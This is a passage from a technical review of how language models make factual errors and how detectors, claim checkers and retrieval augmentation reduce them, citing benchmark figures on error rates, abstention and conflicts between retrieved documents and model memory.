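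The paper calls the first term on the right side "squared bias" and the second "risk". Suppose the smaller model gives two dates a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Then δ is −0.47 for the first date and 0.92 for the second. The average is 0.22, so squared bias is 0.05, while risk is 0.48. The two models are fairly close on average, but the smaller one can end up far from the reference if it picks the second date.

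Risk made up 31% of the total at 1.7 billion parameters and 49% at 14 billion. Here too the share grew while the amount shrank, because squared bias fell faster with size than risk did.

Chakrabarti then tried to reduce risk as the model wrote an answer. Whenever the reference strongly favored a token that the model underrated, the method changed the model's probabilities for the next few tokens to lower the variance of δ without changing its average. This removed 35–74% of false claims in the rest of the answer across six models. The error rate fell from 22% to 9% in Qwen 3 14B and from 61% to 39% in OLMo 3 7B. Increasing the variance didn't help in the Qwen and OLMo models, so their gains didn't come simply from disturbing the probabilities.

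These figures are an upper bound, as the paper acknowledges. The method needs a larger reference model running alongside, and that model could have written the answer itself. The Qwen and OLMo results rest on about 20 answers per model, and each figure is for the best of several settings, chosen afterward. The method also draws on the reference model's knowledge, since the largest disagreements are often over tokens to which that model assigns almost no probability.

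A second experiment applied the method only between one false claim and the next, and prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. This result is less convincing because the experiment used only answers in which the second claim had been false, so rewriting that claim without the method would also have produced some true ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about half of the claims after a false one are true anyway, and the method prevented only 33–39% of the second false claims.

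### Wrong subjects and wrong details

The most damaging early error is misidentifying the subject of the question, since nearly everything after it will be wrong. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this separately from errors of detail in *KGHaluBench*. They asked 25 models for 200-word overviews of randomly chosen people, works, companies and other subjects from Wikidata. Each overview had to include three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. A program compared each answer with a description of the subject. If the two differed too much, it counted the answer as being about the wrong subject; otherwise, it checked the three facts.

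Between models of 8–32 billion parameters and the larger closed models, errors about the subject fell from 55% to 12% of attempted answers. Errors of detail fell only from about 52% to 27%. The same pattern appears within one family, which is better evidence about size:

| Model | Wrong subject | Wrong details | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6% | 52.5% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.9% | 27.5% | 37.9% |

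The comparison probably understates the progress on details. The program checks details only if the subject is right. Larger models get more obscure subjects right, so the program checks them on harder details. It also counts a missing fact as a wrong one. The program agreed with people on 79% of its decisions about subjects and 88% of those about facts.

Among the stronger models' answers that passed the first stage, 41% had no wrong facts, about 40% had one, and 19% had two or three. If errors were independent and each fact had a 27% chance of being wrong, 39% of answers would have had none. So once the subject was right, errors in the details seem to have been mostly independent of each other. Scale removes many of the errors that can spoil a whole answer, but it leaves isolated mistakes that are harder for a reader to notice.

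### Detectors that rely on uncertainty

Semantic entropy, a common way to detect confabulations, is a score that rises as a model's repeated attempts differ more in meaning. *Reliability Scales Inversely* found that, in long answers, false claims that directly followed another false claim scored 28–34% lower than those that began a run of them, so the detector is less likely to flag them.

A detector that reads only the model's own probabilities can miss the errors that follow a first false claim. The proposed reason is that a false claim makes its own continuation predictable. The model's uncertainty about its next token jumped at the first false claim but lost half of that increase within one token. The measure of risk took three to five tokens to lose half of its increase.

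Part of the result may come from how the test calculates the score. It sorts the other answers by whether they support a claim, contradict it or don't mention it. If an invented detail appears in only one answer, nearly all the others omit it, and the test counts those omissions as agreement. A detector that looked for support would treat them as a sign that the detail may be false. The published comparison also covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how well the detector separates them from true ones.

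The model's internal state seems to contain more information than its output probabilities. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to read the internal state at each token and flag invented names, dates and references as the model writes them. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a basic classifier had a separation score of 0.87 (0.5 is chance) and a version that also slightly adjusted the model scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

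Classifiers trained to detect errors in long answers also worked on short ones, but those trained on short answers did much worse on long ones. Claude labeled the training data using web search. It caught 81% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. The classifiers add almost no computation, but they need access to the model's internals and can miss a false claim made entirely of real names.

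### Checking claim by claim

Programs can also check each claim in a finished answer, as they do with summaries, but against outside sources instead of a supplied text. Zhao and colleagues compared three such programs, including their own, BAFE, on 786 claims that people had also checked.

| Checker | Sources | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
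| SAFE | Google Search, several queries per claim | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google query if needed | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore takes little compute but rejects true claims that the chosen page doesn't mention. The times are based on checking claims one at a time, and running the checks in parallel would shorten them. All three methods are still too slow to flag errors while a model is writing.

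Even 89% agreement is too low to certify a long answer as correct. In one of the experiments, GPT-4o's biographies contained about 60 claims after the first sentence, of which five or six were false. A checker whose labels differ from people's on 11% of claims would get six or seven labels wrong, about as many as there are errors to find. It can still be used to rank models or pick out claims for a person to look up.

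Checking works better if the checker doesn't see the rest of the answer. GPT-4 recognized most of its false justifications only when it saw them in a new conversation. In the running-sum task, telling models to verify their work didn't fully remove the effect of earlier mistakes, but deleting the earlier turns did. A claim checked without the rest of the answer has to make sense on its own, so a program must first replace a phrase like "the film" with the film's title.

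Asking for a shorter answer takes less compute than any of these methods. GPT-4o's short biographies had a lower error rate than its long ones, and because they also made far fewer claims, they were much more likely to be entirely correct. However, a short biography also leaves out many true facts.

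## What retrieval removes and what it leaves

A model that can search can correctly answer a question about a fact it never stored or can't recall. Retrieval augmentation, in which a program finds documents and adds them to the prompt, is therefore the most direct remedy for errors about rare facts. But every step of a search can fail, and some failures cause errors the model wouldn't have made from memory.

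| Step | Errors it can remove | Errors it can leave or introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | None by itself | The model is confident and wrong, so it doesn't search |
| Write the query | None by itself | The query contains an ambiguous name or a false premise |
| Find documents | Facts the model never stored, including recent events | The search misses the right page or finds one about something similar |
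| Read them | Recall failures | The model overlooks the answer or combines facts wrongly |
| Settle conflicts with memory | Outdated facts and misconceptions | The model keeps a wrong answer, or replaces a right one with a false one |
| Answer and cite | Invented references | The cited page is real but doesn't support the claim |

Retrieval should also remove most reversal errors, since a page that names both Tom Cruise and his mother answers the question in either direction.

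### Rare facts and famous ones

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether retrieval weakens the link between accuracy and the number of training documents that mention a fact. When they gave GPT-Neo models a 300-word passage containing the answer, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. They then replaced that passage with three Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. Accuracy was higher than without retrieval at every frequency, especially on rare facts. But BM25 was somewhat better at finding paragraphs about common facts, so accuracy still depended weakly on frequency.

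*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) compared ten models on 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, size helped little. GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and GPT-3 got 19%. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on these questions when it could read one retrieved paragraph.

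For popular subjects, retrieval helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Across all questions, it corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose only from 34% to 41%. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases that retrieval corrected, but in only 14% of those it made wrong. A bad paragraph can do more harm to larger models because they answer more questions correctly without retrieval.

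Mallen and colleagues therefore had the system search only when the popularity of a question's subject was below a threshold, set separately for each kind of question. Small models still searched almost every time, while GPT-3 searched for 40% of questions when it used BM25 for retrieval. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write out background information before answering from memory, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike.

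These systems read one paragraph, while a current assistant can read several pages and search again. The losses on famous subjects are probably smaller now, but they haven't disappeared, because newer models still follow misleading text.

### Missed, misread and overruled documents

The errors that remain after a search can be written as a sum:

failure rate = (1 − c) × f + c × (m + o)

Here c is the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the right answer, and f is how often the model fails when the text doesn't contain it. When the text does contain the answer, m is how often the model misreads it, and o is how often the model gives a wrong answer from memory instead. A page with a false answer counts as a missed document because it lacks the right answer.

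The figures from Mallen and colleagues are detailed enough to fill in most of this formula for GPT-3. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for 42% of questions. GPT-3 failed on about 90% of the others and on about 16% of those where the answer was present:

0.58 × 0.90 + 0.42 × 0.16 ≈ 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59

Missed documents therefore account for 52 of the 59 percentage points, and misread or overridden documents for only 7. Memory could have overridden the paragraph on at most about 5% of questions. In the remaining cases, GPT-3 had answered correctly without the paragraph, so its memory can't have caused the error.

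In this early system, better search would have helped much more than better reading. The balance should shift toward reading as search improves, because the system will miss fewer documents and have more opportunities to misread the ones it finds.

### More documents or a larger model

One way to miss fewer relevant documents is to search a larger collection. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built a searchable store of 1.4 trillion tokens. With less than a tenth of it, Llama 2 7B beat both Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B without retrieval on two sets of factual questions. Accuracy kept rising as the store grew. On MMLU, where questions require more reasoning, retrieval helped every model but didn't let a smaller one overtake a larger one.

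Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of documents and model size in *Less LLM, More Documents*. They split 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and tested five Qwen 3 models on real Google queries. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Parameters | 22 million pages | 264 million pages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.7 | 25.1 | 8.4 |
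| 1.7 billion | 23.7 | 31.3 | 7.6 |
| 4 billion | 28.5 | 34.9 | 6.4 |
| 8 billion | 30.2 | 35.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 32.5 | 37.7 | 5.2 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model overtook the 4-billion-parameter one when it had four times as many pages to search, and the 4-billion-parameter model needed only twice as many to overtake the next size up. The first 22 million pages made the largest difference. With them, the models could answer 16–21% of the questions they had missed when answering from memory, and the next 22 million added only 3–4%. More pages helped because the retrieved text contained the answer more often, while the models' ability to use an answer once they had it barely changed.

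Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fitted a formula for the gain from retrieval:

loss = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

Loss is lower when the model assigns the right answer a higher probability. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the retrieval store. P is the loss without retrieval, and the other letters are fitted constants. On seven of nine tests, the fitted gains from retrieval were larger for smaller models and for models with less training data per parameter.

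But for accuracy on multiple-choice questions, retrieval generally helped larger, better-trained models more. A retrieved document may greatly raise the probability a small model assigns to the right answer, yet the model may still rank a wrong answer higher. So whether retrieval substitutes for size or complements it depends partly on how performance is measured.

A store with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed. Shao and colleagues found steady improvement with much larger stores. The two results seem to conflict, possibly because of the difference in store size and because many of the questions Singh and colleagues used tested common sense or school science. A random sample of web text must be much larger to include the founding year of a particular museum than to include something useful about photosynthesis, so I wouldn't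 use the 91% figure to choose the size of a store for rare facts.

Retrieving text that a model had already seen in training gave 72–92% of the gain from retrieving new text. Much of the benefit therefore comes from access to information the models had already seen, although the experiment doesn't show whether they had failed to store it or failed to recall it.

Larger stores also make searching harder. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), a study of about 512,000 company documents, found that the best search method depended on the size of the collection, and that BM25 led above roughly 10 million tokens. A more elaborate method that works well on a small collection may therefore be the wrong choice for a large one.

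### What retrieval costs

Adding a document to a retrieval store takes far less computation than training a model on it. Shao and colleagues indexed documents with a 177-million-parameter encoder, which processes each token in one forward pass. Training also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. By this estimate, training a 7-billion-parameter model on a token takes about 120 times as much computation as indexing that token.

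When a user asks a question, most of the computation goes into reading the retrieved text. Ning and colleagues estimate that searching one part of their index takes about 7 million arithmetic operations, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs about 6 trillion to read the text and answer.

If a question and its answer take 100 tokens together and the retrieved text adds 2,000, the model has to process 21 times as many tokens. A model 21 times as large could answer without retrieval for roughly the same computation. By Li's fitted lines for rare facts, that increase in size would add about 10 points of accuracy in tier 6 and 3 in tier 7. Retrieval adds much more accuracy for the same computation if the search usually finds the right page. For famous facts, it may waste computation, since even a small model often answers correctly without it.

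Retrieval can also make users wait longer for answers. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), when the collection grew from 5,000 to 50,000 documents, the time needed to answer 95% of queries rose by 87%, to about 7 seconds. A more careful setup raised the faithfulness score from 0.79 to 0.93 but took about 18 seconds.

### When the documents don't contain the answer

Adding documents often makes a model less likely to abstain, even when the search has failed and it should. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a text sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. If the question is where Bob was born, a text that gives only his mother's birthplace is insufficient, but adding that all her children were born in New York makes it sufficient.

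Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of the test questions without documents and on 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents answered many of the questions. But when they didn't, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. The larger models used sufficient documents well and had trouble mainly with insufficient ones, whereas the smaller models often failed with both.

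Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, isolated this problem by giving models the same question with two versions of a document, one with the necessary information and one without it. They told the models to use only the document and to reply "I don't know" if it lacked the answer. The first two columns of results are averages over four question sets. The last two show how often models gave the document's answer when it was true and when it contradicted reality.

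| Model | Answered without enough information | Abstained despite enough | Followed true document | Followed contradicting document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 9% | 84% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 10% | 85% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 48% | 11% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18% | 27% | 83% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 34% | 8% | 90% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking | 56% | 4% | 90% | 48% |

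Llama models improved with size, but in the Qwen family the 32-billion-parameter model answered without enough information nearly twice as often as the 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model also abstained much more often when it had enough information, so part of its advantage was general caution. Enabling thinking made the 32-billion-parameter model even less cautious.

Training on both versions of each document reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B answered multi-step questions without enough information, from 57% to 18%, while needless abstentions rose only from 7% to 11%.

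The pairing was essential because when the sufficient documents came from one dataset and the insufficient ones from another, the model learned to recognize the dataset. After one such run, it answered 63% of the multi-step questions it should have declined and declined 62% of the simpler ones it should have answered.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a second model judge whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. In a test by Joren and colleagues on 115 examples, the best judge was right 93% of the time. Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would be too strict, because leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some questions were easy to guess, and in other cases the model filled a gap from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and set a threshold for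 answering. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share it got right by 2–10%.

### When the documents contradict memory

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts a 2021 study in which models kept their own answers about 47% of the time with a later one in which they followed the document about 96% of the time. The first study swapped names in existing passages, leaving other details that fitted the original name. The second used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

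Jeripity Venkata tested five recent models on 450 questions, adding one false sentence before each, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis). Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98% of the time. When the models answered from memory before they were given the sentence, these figures fell to 85% and 84%.

In this second setting, Llama 4 Maverick gave up its answer for 85% of the least popular subjects but only 54% of the most popular. A model with a weak memory of a fact is thus more likely to accept both corrections and falsehoods.

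A prompt with only one sentence and a question is an extreme test, because it can reasonably be read as a request to use the sentence. When told to answer from their own knowledge instead, the five models followed the false sentence in 6–71% of cases. The models in the table above followed contradicting documents much less often, even though they were told to use only those documents. Longer passages may contain more clues that something is wrong, or make the altered fact harder to find.

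The evidence on size is just as mixed. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were better at resisting a false claim in a preceding text but more inclined to copy irrelevant words from it. They measured how much the text raised a model's score for a wrong token. For the question of Germany's capital, the text might be "The capital of Germany is Munich" or just a random word such as "Calculator". From 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the effect of the false statement fell from 9.7 to 2.3, while the effect of the random word rose from 0.8 to 2.0.

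*That's Deprecated!* (2025) also found that larger models kept more closely to memory. Other tests show the reverse:

- In *When Context Misleads* (2026), resistance to misleading text generally declined with size among Qwen 3 base models. Most of the effect came from worked examples in the prompt.
- ConflictBank, a 2024 dataset that *MillStone* (2025) describes, showed larger models to be more susceptible to conflicting information than smaller ones in the same family.
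- *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tested models on outdated notes with recent timestamps. The timestamps misled larger models more, apparently because those models were better at reading dates. In one test, labeling the current information stopped an 8-billion-parameter model from relying on the old note at all.

These results fit together if larger models recall more facts and make better use of cues in the prompt. They would then be less likely to accept a false claim about a famous fact, but more influenced by a misleading example or date. Greater resistance isn't always an improvement, because a model that rejects every document that contradicts its memory will never correct an outdated fact or a misconception. It needs to identify the more reliable source, and none of these studies shows that size alone gives a model this ability.

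Documents can also contradict one another. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* and found that they handled such conflicts poorly and favored whichever evidence came first. In ConflictBank, larger models favored later evidence. Either bias makes the answer depend on the order of the search results.

Conflicting evidence was also the hardest case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tested 17 models as agents on two versions of each task, one in which the model should act and one in which it shouldn't. The models handled both versions correctly 28% of the time when the evidence conflicted, compared with 67% when they lacked a necessary tool.

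### Real pages that don't support the claim

Language models often invent references when they write them from memory. An assistant that copies its references from search results is unlikely to invent one, but the page it cites may cover the right subject without supporting the sentence that cites it.

Zhang and colleagues removed the key information from documents and found that every model still sometimes answered correctly, presumably from memory. In most model families, larger models did this more often. If an assistant then cites the document, the claim is true but the citation doesn't support it. Larger models could therefore produce more of these unsupportive citations, even as fewer of their claims are false.

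The remedy is to have a program compare each claim with the page it cites. The program needs the exact passage, because a link to a 40-page judgment leaves the reader to do most of the checking. The program can still miss unsupported statements, as the faithfulness judges described earlier did.

### Errors that search doesn't reach

Search can't correct an answer that the model never checks. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions without searching because it is confident, and 10 of those answers are wrong. Even a perfect search on the other 30 would leave 10% of all the answers wrong. Stated confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to search, since it was high at every model size in Shen's tests.

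The popularity rule used by Mallen and colleagues does not rely on the model's confidence, but it can fail to trigger a search for obscure details about famous subjects, such as the year a well-known bridge opened. Always searching would prevent this, but it would add delay and expose the model to more bad pages.

A model can also accept a false premise after a search. If someone asks why a nonexistent treaty failed, the search will probably return pages about real treaties, and the model may build an answer from them. Finding no page about something is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist, except in a few complete lists such as software registries.

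Weak sources are harder to deal with, because a false page can appear to answer the question. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models repeated a planted false answer 66–69% of the time on one set of questions. Telling the models to abstain when information was missing didn't solve the problem, because the passage did contain an answer. A popular misconception poses the same risk if the search returns several pages that repeat it. Comparing sources helps only if they didn't copy from one another.

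Some facts aren't in any document the system can search. Badhe and colleagues point to communities whose historical records were digitized late or unevenly, and to practical knowledge, such as diagnostic routines and legal procedures, that few people write down. Adding documents can fill some gaps. For example, a company can add its private files to the collection the system searches, and an archive can scan its records.
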